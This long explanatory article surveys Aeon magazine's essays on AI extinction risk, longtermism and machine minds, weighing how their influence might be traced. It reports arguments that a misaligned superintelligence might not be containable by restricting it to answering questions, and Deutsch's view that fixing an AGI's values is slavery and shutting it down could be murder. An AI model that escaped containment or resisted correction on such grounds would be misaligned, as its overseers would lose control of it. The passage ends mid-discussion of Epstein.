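# Aeon magazine and the public debate on AI risk and machine minds

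## What is Aeon, and how could one tell whether it influenced a debate?

Aeon is a free online magazine that publishes long essays on science, philosophy, society and the arts, many of them by academics. Paul and Brigid Hains, an Australian couple living in London, founded it in September 2012, and it now has offices in London, Melbourne and New York. It published essays on artificial intelligence, human extinction and the nature of consciousness from its first weeks. Some writers warned that advanced AI could end human history, some thought the warning was confused, and others wrote about what a mind is and whether a machine could have one. Much of this appeared years before ChatGPT's release in 2022 brought such questions to a mass public. Telling whether the essays changed anyone's thinking is harder than it looks.

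### Founders and funders

The British company behind the magazine dates from January 2012, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for AEON MEDIA LIMITED (07920160)*. The first essays went online in September as a preview before the official launch on 1 October. McAthy (2012), in *New digital magazine AEON will 'delve behind the news'*, reported that Aeon planned to publish one long piece every weekday, free to read, with a minimum of 1,200 or 1,500 words and a maximum of 6,000 or 7,000. Brigid Hains, an environmental historian by training, said in Frost Magazine's *Brigid Hains On The Launch of Aeon* that the founders would spend a year or so building a following before looking for revenue, perhaps from micro-payments, subscriber services or live events.

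Aeon registered as a charity in Australia in July 2016, and its affiliate Aeon America has charitable status under US tax law, so donors in both countries can deduct their gifts. Robert Cottrell, who edits the recommendation site The Browser, wondered in The Missing Slate's *Spotlight Site* (2016) how the magazine had survived until then, and guessed that Paul Hains had "deep pockets". The publisher now tells readers of Psyche, Aeon's sister magazine on psychology, philosophy and the arts, that it relies on their donations, takes no advertising and will never put up a paywall.

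Tax filings give a partial picture of Aeon's finances. ProPublica's *Aeon America Inc* lists the American affiliate's 2023 revenue as $771,126, with 64.8% from contributions (a category that combines readers' gifts and grants) and the rest from payment for services. In 2020, contributions made up 97.7% of revenue. More than two thirds of the spending went to pay. These figures cover only the American affiliate, and the Australian parent's accounts might look quite different.

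Foundations have paid for particular batches of essays. Templeton Religion Trust's *Aeon Magazine* records a grant of $134,327 for a year of publishing on science and "the Big Questions", starting in October 2017. The John Templeton Foundation, a related philanthropy, then paid for 16 essays, 16 shorter pieces and 4 videos, with the science of consciousness among the themes. A later grant from the same foundation covered another 12 essays and work for Psyche. When it announced the first of its grants, the foundation said that Aeon's editors and writers keep full control over what they write. That may well be true, but the funding could still influence which subjects Aeon covers, since paying for essays on consciousness produces more of them. None of the three grants named artificial intelligence as a theme.

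### How an essay comes about

An Aeon essay begins when an editor approaches a writer or a writer sends in a pitch. In *What I seek in the PitchFest*, senior editor Pamela Weintraub (2024) asked for "true expertise or lived experience" and offered journalists $1,800 and academics $500 for a long essay. Richard Fisher commissions the essays on technology and the physical sciences. On his Aeon staff page, *Richard Fisher*, he says most of his writers are academics, expert professionals or people who have written books, and he asks for a psychological, philosophical or historical view of technology. An Aeon essay on AI is therefore more likely to discuss what intelligence is than how engineers train a model.

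Author and editor then work through drafts together. The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2025) posted a call for mathematicians in which Fisher offered £600 and the help of an experienced editor, a fact checker and an art editor. He said he would particularly like to hear from people early in their careers. For many of the scholars the Templeton money supported, an Aeon piece was to be their first attempt at writing for the general public. A fact checker can catch a wrong date, but unlike in peer review, no panel of specialists has to find the argument sound before it appears.

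How easily an essay's influence can be traced also depends on who wrote it. An academic who writes for Aeon has often already made the argument in a paper or book, and the essay restates it for people who would never read either. If the idea later appears in a speech or policy document, it may have come from the essay or the earlier work, and usually nobody can tell which. Ross Andersen, who wrote Aeon's best-known essay on extinction risk, is by contrast a journalist. The ideas in that essay belong mostly to the people he interviewed, and he could bring them a much larger readership.

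### How an essay reaches readers

Aeon also ran a strand called Ideas until May 2020, according to a copy of its self-description in Hospitality Net's *Aeon Media Group Ltd*. The strand then moved to Psyche. Ideas published short arguments of about 1,000 words, which other publications could reprint free of charge under a Creative Commons licence, a standard public permission to copy a work on stated conditions. The pieces appeared in very different places. The Atlantic and the BBC carried Aeon articles in 2017. *Science funding is a gamble so let’s give out money by lottery* (2017), a post on Equality by Lot, a blog about choosing people and projects at random, reprinted a piece by the Cambridge researcher Shahar Avin. Reprints carried a small counter with an instruction not to remove it, presumably so that Aeon could measure readership on other sites. Aeon does not seem to publish the totals.

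Aeon sets stricter terms for republishing full essays. Under its *Syndication Request*, a publication that wants to reprint one must pay $650, wait at least three days if it publishes in English online, and run the whole text unless an editor agrees to changes. Teachers who want an essay for a student reading pack have to ask Aeon, but how many do so is unknown. *All HSPS*, a resource page from Homerton College, Cambridge, recommends the magazine as a whole, which is slight evidence that teachers use Aeon but doesn't show that they use any particular essay.

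At Aeon's launch, Brigid Hains was already planning recorded interviews and spoken essays, and the magazine now releases full-length audio readings. The reading of *Geist in the machine*, in which Peter Wolfendale (2026) asks whether people can build artificial souls, lasts 47 minutes.

Fisher's 2025 call put Aeon's audience at about one million readers a month. An earlier, undated announcement from the John Templeton Foundation, which followed the 2017–18 grant, gave a figure of about 1.3 million, but that included social media followers as well as website visitors. The two figures therefore cannot show whether readership grew or shrank. Neither is broken down by essay, as a study of influence would require.

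### The Cambridge partnership

One of Aeon's institutional ties, to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, bears directly on AI risk. CSER's co-founders include the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, submitted to the British Parliament by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, says that CSER studies and works to mitigate risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. In *Science funding is a gamble so let's give out money by lottery*, a short notice from about March 2017, CSER announced Avin's article and described itself as "an Aeon Partner".

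The public record contains little else about the partnership. It omits the start and end dates, the terms, and whether money changed hands. In June 2016 Aeon still described itself as "not affiliated with any other organisation or political group", in a text preserved in ChinaFile's *Aeon Magazine*. The partnership may have come later, or Aeon may not have considered a partnership an affiliation. Aeon has also had partnerships with Princeton University Press, MIT Press and the HowTheLightGetsIn festival, so it did not reserve the label for campaigners.

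The partnership does suggest that researchers at the centre had an easy way into Aeon. Huw Price, its academic director at the time, had published *Now it's time to prepare for the Machinocene* (2016) there, calling for preparation for machines that might outstrip human intelligence. Other outlets could and did reprint it, as in The Long and Short's *We need the best of human intelligence*. But Avin's article was about research grants and never mentioned extinction, and these links are not enough to infer that Aeon took the centre's side on AI. The articles it printed are better evidence, and they included work by prominent critics of AI risk as well as by the people they were criticising.

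### The ideas in dispute

An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* gives his definition alongside a shorter one from Toby Ord, who says such risks "threaten to destroy humanity’s long-term potential". Both definitions also cover a global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if billions of people went on living under it.

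The word "potential" brings in a judgement about what a good future would contain, and critics have gone after exactly this. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the dominant approach in the field measures loss by utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist standards that most people do not share. Utilitarians judge outcomes by total well-being, and transhumanists want technology to carry people beyond their present biological limits. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a moral priority of our time, in strong versions the first one. (Luke Kemp, as it happens, has written for Aeon too.)

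Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford that studied existential risk from 2005 until it closed in 2024. One of its main concerns was superintelligence, a machine intelligence far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. People often worry about AGI because they expect it to lead, perhaps quickly, to a superintelligence with goals that its makers failed to get right.

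Consciousness is a different topic, although popular writing mixes the two. A creature or system is conscious if it has experiences, that is, if there is something it is like to be it. Many philosophers think that anything conscious has moral status, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake, as people and many animals do. A machine could be extremely dangerous without feeling anything, so an essay that disproves machine consciousness barely affects the argument about extinction.

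### What would count as influence

A link or a word of praise is the weakest evidence of influence. Gizmodo's *Is artificial intelligence more of a threat to humanity than an asteroid*, from the science site io9, called an essay by Andersen "fascinating", quoted a passage and directed readers to the rest. Longform's *Aeon*, a page of recommended reading, lists a February 2021 essay by Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe. Someone liked these essays and brought them more readers, but we don't know what any of those people came to believe.

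A reprint is somewhat better evidence of influence, because it puts the full text in front of new readers. Paying $650 to reprint a long essay is a stronger endorsement than copying an Ideas piece, which cost nothing, but it still shows only that an editor thought the essay deserved readers.

A count of scholarly citations can mislead in both directions, though it looks like more solid evidence because the citations come from people who work on the subject. It misses nearly all readers, including a civil servant who remembers an essay in a meeting or a student who changes course because of one. Even an academic whom an Aeon essay persuaded may prefer to cite the author's book or journal article, which looks more respectable. A high count may also reflect very little agreement. Magazine essays tend to state a view boldly and in plain English, which makes them convenient to disagree with, and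 twenty papers could cite the same essay as the clearest example of a mistake. The essay would then have influenced the debate by helping to define what it was about, but the citations would not show that it had persuaded anyone. Somebody has to read the citing passages to tell agreement from disagreement.

A mention in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, where specialists write the entries and other specialists review them, suggests that an *Aeon* essay has become a standard statement of some position. A Wikipedia link is weaker evidence, because anyone can add one and a free magazine is easier to link to than a journal behind a paywall.

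Published replies are stronger evidence than any of these, because the writer has to follow the argument closely enough to answer it. Avin's article on grant lotteries is a small example. Under the reprint at Equality by Lot, a reader objected that funders could split the money equally among researchers instead. Avin joined the discussion, looked up the American figures and worked out that an equal split of all federal research money for universities would come to about $99,800 per researcher per year. He conceded that this made the rival scheme "just about viable", but doubted that so much of the budget could be diverted to it. The argument had an effect here, on Avin as much as on anyone, that a citation index would not record. However, a reply cannot show that the wider public, or even the person replying, was persuaded.

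The best evidence is a person's statement that an essay changed what they did, such as taking up a research topic, moving a grant or leaving a job. Such statements are rare. People also misremember, and they like tidy stories about the moment when everything became clear, so a dated remark from the time is more reliable than a recollection ten years later.

Even then, the same thing might have happened without the essay. Someone who came across Bostrom's ideas in Aeon in 2013 could have found them the following year in his bestseller *Superintelligence*, and might well have reached the same conclusions. It is easier to credit an essay when its author had no larger platform from which the same readers would have heard the argument anyway.

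## What did Aeon's essays say for and against AI risk?

In February 2013, Aeon published *Omens*, its best-known essay on human extinction. Ross Andersen visited Nick Bostrom and his colleagues at FHI and reported why they thought humanity might destroy itself, possibly by building a machine more intelligent than people. Aeon later published essays on both sides. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then also at Oxford, dismissed the danger in 2016. Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe wrote an essay for the magazine in 2021, and later that year Émile P. Torres attacked the longtermist thinking behind much of the research. No scholarly citation counts are available for any of the four essays, so the only evidence that anyone used them comes from blogs, encyclopedia articles, reissues and named replies.

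### Why machines worried Bostrom more than exploding stars

Andersen writes that Bostrom "isn't too concerned about extinction risks from nature", and describes some of those risks. A star explodes somewhere in the Milky Way about every 50 years, and a close one could blow away Earth's atmosphere. A passing star could throw the planets out into cold space. The blog post *As The Dinosaurs Discovered, Our Solar System Has Its Own Dangers* quotes this passage.

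Our species' long survival is a good reason to be calm about natural extinction risks. *Homo sapiens* has lived with the threat of supernovae, asteroids and volcanoes for at least 200,000 years. If nature had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping us out each year, the odds of lasting that long would be about 1 in 500 million. At 1 in 100,000 they would be about 1 in 7, so the true rate is probably no higher than that. This calculation has a weakness, because only a species that survived could make it. But other mammal species typically last around a million years, which also suggests that the natural risk is low.

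Humans have survived for 200,000 years, but almost all of that time was without nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, and all of it was without a machine cleverer than its makers. That record is therefore almost no evidence that we will survive the next hundred years with them. Man-made risks are worse than natural ones in this sense, and the argument rests as much on our ignorance as on the danger.

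The case about AI in particular has two steps, and the first compares people with chimpanzees. The gap in intelligence between the two species is small on any broad scale, yet there are billions of people while chimpanzees are endangered. The conclusion is that a modest lead in intelligence can be decisive. But human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees millions of years ago and stayed rare for nearly all the time since, and one person alone in a forest does not dominate the chimpanzees there. People became dominant through language, tools and numbers, which built up over many generations. A machine might go through that process faster, since it can copy itself and work quickly, but the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't show that it would.

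The second step is about goals. FHI's researchers warned Andersen against picturing a superintelligence as a very clever person. A machine has whatever aims its construction gives it, and these need not include concern for people. Almost any large project uses land, energy and materials that people also need, so a powerful system could ruin us without hating us, much as builders ignore the ants on a site. This step seems to me sounder than the first, but it shows only that indifference is possible. How likely it is depends on how engineers train the system. Andersen also reports the researchers' doubts that limiting a superintelligence to answering questions would contain it.

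The essay then discusses why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, even though the galaxy is old and has billions of planets. The economist Robin Hanson calls the likely explanation the Great Filter, a step between dead matter and a civilisation spreading among the stars that almost nothing gets past. If that step was the origin of life, humanity has already passed it, but if it comes later, perhaps when a species invents something it can't control, the absence of other civilisations is a bad sign. Bostrom therefore hopes that Mars is sterile, because a second origin of life so close by would suggest that the hard step lies ahead. The reasoning holds, but the lack of other civilisations is consistent with either case, so by itself it gives no reason to expect disaster.

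Bostrom told Andersen that a chapter he was writing on AI had grown into its own book. That book, *Superintelligence*, came out over a year later, in 2014, so Aeon's readers heard its argument early, though not first. Bostrom was studying existential risks as early as 2001, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 book chapter about him.

Readers shared the essay quickly. In February 2013 the blogger Jason Kottke, in *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?*, called one section "the most harrowing thing I've read in months". The Long Now Foundation, which promotes very long-term thinking, summarised Andersen's account of why extinction would be so bad, including his image of humanity as a "fire hose of future lives". On a forum where people already discussed AI risk, one reader thought the essay was perhaps the best introduction to the subject for a general audience.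 Kottke had linked to an earlier Andersen interview with Bostrom only the week before, and the others were already interested in the far future. The essay clearly appealed to such people, but it is harder to say whether it persuaded anyone who had never thought about extinction.

### The case that the fear is a distraction

The closest Aeon came to publishing a reply was Floridi's *Should we be afraid of AI?*, three years later, although it was aimed at Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Floridi began by imagining someone entering a dark room, who can panic about monsters or turn on the light and avoid the furniture. The monsters stand for ultraintelligent machines. He traced the fear of them to Irving John Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would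 set off an "intelligence explosion". Floridi preferred to look at Tay, a 2016 chatbot that picked up Holocaust denial from Twitter users and that Microsoft shut down after 16 hours.

Floridi divided the debate into two camps, which he called churches. Singularitarians believe that ultraintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it might dominate humanity, and that people alive today have a duty to prevent this or make it benign. "AItheists" believe that computers only shuffle symbols and so can never think. Floridi thought both were wrong. He considered true AI, meaning the thinking machines of films, "not logically impossible" but "utterly implausible".

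His best argument is that "could" covers both plausible risks and things that are merely logically possible. A person who already feels unwell could be sick tomorrow, and a person could also be a butterfly dreaming that it is human, but only the first is worth planning for. Anyone who wants the world to prepare for superintelligence therefore has to show that it is a plausible risk, like the illness, and that was a fair demand in 2016.

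His reasons for putting it with the butterfly were weaker. He wrote that nobody knew how to begin engineering true AI, partly because we understand so little of our own brains. This assumes that engineers must understand intelligence before they can produce it, but the makers of large language models made a lot of progress without that understanding, by training on vast amounts of text. He also pointed to problems that no algorithm can solve, but as far as anyone knows, people can't solve them in general either, and a machine could be dangerous without solving them.

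Floridi's Aeon essay reworks *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, an article he wrote for an American Philosophical Association newsletter in spring 2015. The article already contains the churches, the dogmas and the verdict, but it is ruder and has better jokes. It calls worry about superintelligence "laughable", while the Aeon essay says only that readers shouldn't lose sleep over it. One joke comes from The Economist, which projected from the growth of farmed turkeys since 1929 that they would be as big as people in 150 years. Floridi used it to argue that exponential growth usually levels off. That is true, but the example doesn't show whether AI will level off below human ability or far above it. He also promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in a Turing Test competition before 16 July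 2018, but none did.

Floridi made much the same case in the Financial Times, in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, which drew a sharper response than the Aeon essay. The Next Web (2016) ran a reply in February, three months before the Aeon essay, calling him a "Mickey Mouse" philosopher and objecting that the fact that something hasn't happened yet doesn't rule it out. The objection is correct, but Floridi had already granted the possibility. A blogger who quoted the Aeon essay at length in *Philosophy doesn't do nuance* (2017) was friendlier and agreed that the Singularitarians had made their belief impossible to refute, but doubted Floridi's assurance that humanity keeps a special role. The blogger expected technology eventually to overtake any ability we might cite as the reason for that role.

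Simeone (2022), in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, compared Floridi with Bostrom as storytellers. In Simeone's reading, Bostrom thinks a bare possibility deserves planning if the harm is large enough, while Floridi asks for plausibility first. Bostrom describes sudden, spectacular violence, whereas Floridi draws attention to what the environmental writer Rob Nixon calls "slow violence", harm that builds up out of sight. Simeone's example is biased software. The comparison explains why the two men rarely engage each other, but it can't settle which of them is right about the technology. Simeone cites Floridi's newsletter article and a 2020 editorial but not the Aeon essay, because an academic version of the argument was available.

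In 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, Floridi repeated the forecast in an expanded version of the essay, *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*. He wrote that current and foreseeable machines had zero intelligence, the same as an abacus, and that adding zeros still gives zero. He also wrote that no program had passed the Turing Test.

Floridi's forecast now looks wrong if "true AI" means a machine that can do the intellectual work people do. By February 2026 a commentary in Nature had declared that AGI was already here because large language models show enough breadth and depth across many domains. Salvaggio (2026) disputed this in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* and questioned the theory of mind the commentary relied on. Floridi can still defend his forecast by saying that the machines perform without understanding.

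Fontevecchia's *Luciano Floridi* (2026) introduces Floridi as holding that AI is agency rather than intelligence, and that it acts and produces effects without understanding anything. In November 2026 he told the Italian news agency Italpress, in *IA, Floridi “Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa, i dati* (2026), that there is a "good fear" to have of an extremely powerful tool, and named control, data and environmental damage as the real worries. He has not softened towards the Singularitarians. In December the Brazilian site Combate Racismo Ambiental reposted an interview with him, *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda* (2026), whose headline attributes to him the view that the theory of an AI apocalypse is a sum of disinformation, propaganda, interests and greed.

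The defence undermines much of the reassurance he offered in 2016. An announcement of one of his lectures, Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, describes systems that solve problems and shape outcomes without understanding or intention. That is enough for the argument in *Omens*, because a machine that pursues the wrong goal effectively is dangerous whether or not it understands what it is doing.

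### Surveillance as a safeguard

In *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe write mostly about inventions in general rather than superintelligence. They picture human creativity as drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been good for us, and some have been mixed. A black ball would be a technology that invariably destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn. Their "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that the urn holds at least one black ball. They don't claim to know that this is true, but they argue that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

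Their main example is an alternative history of physics. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. They ask what would have happened if glass, metal and a battery had been enough. Secrecy would have failed because others would have made the same discovery, and a ban on the materials would have failed because they are everywhere. Sooner or later somebody would have set off a bomb out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity.

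The authors call the people who would do such a thing the "apocalyptic residual". Their strongest point is about numbers. If one person in ten million would use the weapon, a world of eight billion has 800 of them. If education or therapy halved that number, 400 would remain, any of whom could destroy a city, so the risk hardly falls until the number is close to zero.

Other black balls would be dangerous even without fanatics. If a country could destroy its rival's whole arsenal in one strike, each side might attack out of fear that the other was about to. If the climate were far more sensitive to carbon, ordinary drivers and electricity users could ruin the planet without anyone wanting to.

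The authors think that stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe and that remaking human nature is hardly feasible. That leaves them with extremely reliable policing and a world order able to make every state cooperate. To show what the policing might involve, they imagine everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device round the neck. Its cameras and microphones feed computers that look for suspicious behaviour and alert an officer. AI is part of the protection in this scheme, and it helps to watch the officers too.

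The essay adapts a paper Bostrom published in the journal Global Policy in 2019. In the introduction to *Technology That Could End Humanity* (2019), an interview about that paper, WIRED had already suggested that "the cure might be worse than the cause". Bostrom and van der Merwe accept much of this objection. They write that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. Even building the system and leaving it switched off creates a risk of what they call "turnkey totalitarianism". But they also see a danger in waiting, since a black ball might give only days of warning and the system would take years to build. They decline to say whether its benefits would outweigh its risks, and suggest starting with tighter control of biotechnology.

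Despite their caution, readers still argue over whether Bostrom recommends mass surveillance or only describes what a vulnerable world would require. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Surveillance therefore makes sense only if it lowers the chance of devastation by more than it raises the chance of such a tyranny, and the essay gives no figure for either. The urn may also mislead, because it gives each ball a fixed colour, whereas the danger of an invention often depends on what people have already invented. A new virus, for example, is less of a threat to a world that can make vaccines in weeks.

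TYPE III AUDIO, a narration service, reissued a recording of Bostrom and van der Merwe's essay that another company, Curio, had made. Wikipedia's article *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, in a copy from March 2026, cites the essay alongside the 2019 paper but gives the essay's year as 2022. The idea has entered reference works, though probably mostly because of the paper, which came out two years before the essay.

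### The charge against longtermism

Eight months later Aeon published Torres's *Against longtermism*, an attack on the philosophy Bostrom had helped to inspire. The essay appeared under the name Phil Torres. Torres had published a book defending the philosophy four years earlier, but now thought it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world". According to Wikipedia's article *Émile P. Torres*, Torres had also written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk.

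The charge depends on multiplying a small change in risk by a huge number of future people. If 100 trillion people could live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000 is worth ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people now alive. Anyone who accepts this reasoning without limits has a reason to put a tiny reduction in that risk ahead of relieving almost any present suffering. Torres feared that people with power would reason this way and neglect poverty or climate change because neither seemed likely to cause human extinction, or even excuse serious harm for the sake of a vast future.

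Defenders answered on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* accused Torres of selective quotation. Torres quoted Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be priorities one to four, but left out the start of the sentence, which limits the claim to standard utilitarians. Another member complained that Torres had mistaken one brand of technological utopianism for longtermism as a whole. A third thought Torres's distrust of technological progress implied changes more radical than most people would accept, particularly in poorer countries.

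The complaint about the quotation is fair and important, because with the missing words restored, the passage states what one theory implies rather than giving a command. But the complaint doesn't fully answer the charge. Torres was asking what the reasoning could permit someone who took it seriously to do, and a defender has to say what would stop that person. Many longtermists answer that rights and duties to living people limit what anyone may do for the future. Those limits come from outside the arithmetic, however, and Torres could reply that the arithmetic itself has none.

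The philosopher Rupert Read, in *Is “longtermism” the cure or the sickness?*, found the argument in Torres's Aeon essay "wholly convincing". An op-ed in Common Dreams took up Torres's criticism that a longtermist lens can distort how we see current problems, but it appeared on 10 October 2021, before the Aeon essay. Torres had already attacked longtermism in the magazine Current Affairs, so people who later repeated the argument did not necessarily get it from Aeon.

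Wikipedia's rules favour edited publications over forum posts as sources, so its editors can cite Torres's Aeon essay much more easily than the forum rebuttals, however careful those are.

### Advocates and critics

Two of the four essays argue for taking existential risk seriously, and two argue against doing so. Huw Price's 2016 essay, which calls for preparing for machines that outstrip us, is a third in favor. David Deutsch's essay on AGI is mainly about what minds are, so it belongs to a different argument. The five essays on risk were chosen because people noticed them, so they can't show what Aeon's editors generally preferred. None is later than 2021, so they also can't show how the magazine has treated the subject since ChatGPT.

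The count also groups together critics who have little in common. Floridi thinks the danger is imaginary. Torres objects to what people might use that danger to justify, but has favoured a moratorium on developing some technologies, which suggests that Torres does not think them harmless.

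## What did Aeon's essays say about minds, brains and machines?

Two Aeon essays that started from opposite premises about the mind drew long and sometimes furious replies. In October 2012 the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argued that a computer could certainly think like a person, but that nobody had any idea how to make one do so. In May 2016 the psychologist Robert Epstein argued that the brain isn't a computer. Other writers in the magazine asked what we would owe a machine that could suffer, and in 2026 Peter Wolfendale asked whether we should build machines with souls.

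### Deutsch's missing theory

In "Creative blocks", Deutsch argues that AGI must be possible because of a result from physics, the universality of computation. Given enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can emulate, to any precision, whatever the laws of physics make an object do. The brain is a physical object, so some program would do everything a brain does. The philosopher John Searle had complained that people always compare the mind with their newest machine, once the steam engine and later the telegraph. Deutsch replied that universality follows from known physics and isn't a comparison. Floridi later made a much weaker claim than Deutsch's, that true AI is not logically impossible.

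In an abridged text that the Oxford Martin School (2012) put online, Deutsch wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" towards building an AGI in six decades, and he blamed bad philosophy. He argued that people are distinctive because they create new explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, as the philosopher Karl Popper described. In his view, AI researchers mistakenly assumed that a mind extracts its theories from repeated experience, a process called induction.

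Deutsch's counterexample was the calendar. He had seen the year begin with 19 on thousands of consecutive days, until one day it began with 20. Extrapolating would have misled him, but he wasn't surprised, because he understood how calendars work. His other example was dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity. If you want a program that explains what dark matter is, you can't give the programmers a list of acceptable explanations to aim for, because then you would already have thought of them yourself. The Guardian's abridged version omits both examples. In *Why no AGI?*, the Conscious Entities blogger described reading that version first and thinking Deutsch had missed several points, then finding from the full essay that he understood them very well.

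Deutsch also argued that if creating explanations is what makes someone a person, then an AGI is a person, and taking away its computer could be murder. He asked how many votes a program copied onto several machines should have, and what a society would do if a rogue programmer made billions of such people. He considered fixing an AGI's values in advance to be slavery. He answered fears of a machine that would turn the universe into paperclips by saying that an exceptionally creative human can do enormous harm too, and that good ideas have to defeat bad ones on any hardware. This answer is hard to accept because, as he had pointed out himself, anyone could copy an AGI program at the touch of a button. A society facing a billion copies of one hostile mind would be in a much worse position than one facing a gifted criminal, who lives among many people of similar ability.

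### What his readers made of it

Readers on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, debated the essay in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. One objected that a program could generate hypotheses about dark matter at random and check each against the data, which would be slow but not impossible. Another replied that this was like proposing a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves. The first reader insisted that creativity is "just search" and got the reply that dark matter is "just physics". Both had a point, since creativity is a search, but the hard part is searching efficiently enough to finish.

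The calendar example held up less well. A reader pointed out that a system that had seen only 19s would get the year 2000 wrong, but that people expect a 20 because they learn from vast and varied language, images and sounds. Someone sympathetic to Deutsch replied that the amount of data was irrelevant, since reading the calendar every second would not help. That is true of more data of the same kind, but the objector had asked for different data. Language models later learned from text how years follow one another, much as the objector had described.

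Deutsch ended with the hope that a single idea might be all that was missing. He reasoned that humans have general intelligence and apes do not, so the explanation must lie in the small genetic difference between people and chimpanzees. A LessWrong reader pointed out that if intelligence takes four ingredients and chimpanzees have three, the genetic difference contains only the fourth, but an engineer starting from nothing needs all four.

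The Conscious Entities blogger liked the essay but thought Popper's method was incomplete, because criticism weeds out bad hypotheses but doesn't show which of the countless possible ones to try first. The blogger's answer was recognition, which they argued no algorithm could supply, because applying a rule means first recognising the things it applies to. A commenter replied that this regress could end in something hardwired. The commenter was probably right, since artificial neural networks now recognise faces and speech without anyone writing rules for it.

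According to the notes to the podcast episode *Deutsch's "Creative Blocks": A Decade Later*, the essay also inspired Bruce, the podcaster, to go back to school for a master's degree in AI, although Deutsch had said the answer lay in philosophy, not computer science. Bruce was recalling this about ten years later, but he is unlikely to have misremembered taking the degree.

Other sources make less use of the essay. Gizmodo's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?* called it a must-read, and *Life Among the Machines*, an item in the newsletter NextDraft, linked to it. A podcaster who posts as dchackethal listed it as a reference for an episode on the alleged dangers of AI. The scholarly paper *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science* (2024) relies on Deutsch for the claim that AGI needs a philosophical breakthrough first, and quotes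 his line that expecting AGI without one is like expecting skyscrapers to fly if they are built tall enough.

A harder case is *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author believed for about a decade that AI was humanity's greatest threat, and says that Deutsch's work on universality, creativity and knowledge changed that. The author names no particular text in that passage, and Deutsch had already set out the same ideas at length in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, so the change can't be attributed to his Aeon essay.

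### The mathematics of 2026

Deutsch compared building a mind out of rewards and punishments to curing infections by balancing the bodily humours. Engineers nevertheless did something close to this, rewarding language models for good answers without a theory of creativity. By 2026 the resulting models had solved famous open problems. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is even to approximate the best answer to many problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "The Mathocalypse" that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

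This counts against Deutsch's forecast and shows where the dark matter argument fails. People can check a proof they didn't know beforehand, so they can say exactly what they want from a machine without having already produced it. The LessWrong objector had made this point about checking in reply to Deutsch. Popper's ideas hold up rather better, because a system that tries many ideas and discards the ones that fail is doing something very like conjecture and criticism, although no programmer had to understand Popper to make it do so.

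Part of Deutsch's position still holds. Physics has no equivalent of a proof checker, and a good explanation of dark matter would have to do more than fit the observations. Mathematicians had also posed the conjecture long before a machine settled it, and Deutsch now relies mainly on this difference between posing a problem and solving it. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, still wanted AGIs to be free to conjecture, a proposal the book's editor said several other contributors would consider dangerous. More recently, he responded to a test that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed for a future GPT-8. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" and that we know people are general intelligences by telling their story.

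He had already written in 2012 that a new intelligence must control its own learning, so he did not invent this standard after machines had passed the old one. But his emphasis has moved from creating explanations to choosing which problems to care about. That is much harder to test, because a language model can generate a reason for choosing a problem whether or not it chose one.

### Epstein's empty brain

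Deutsch took it for granted that the brain computes. Epstein, in *The empty brain*, denied that it stores or processes information at all. He wrote that people had explained the mind first as clay with a spirit in it, then as a system of fluids, as clockwork and as a telegraph. The computer, he argued, is only the latest metaphor and will be abandoned like the others. Searle had made the same complaint. The failure of earlier comparisons is a reason to be suspicious of the current one, but it does not show that the computer metaphor is false.

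As evidence, Epstein described a classroom exercise in which a student draws a dollar bill on the board from memory, then draws it again while looking at a real one. Jinny Hyun, an intern at his institute, made both drawings for the essay. Although she had seen thousands of dollar bills, her first drawing was far worse than her second. Epstein concluded that her brain contained no stored picture to retrieve, and that seeing dollar bills had merely changed her brain so that she could partly relive the experience of seeing one.

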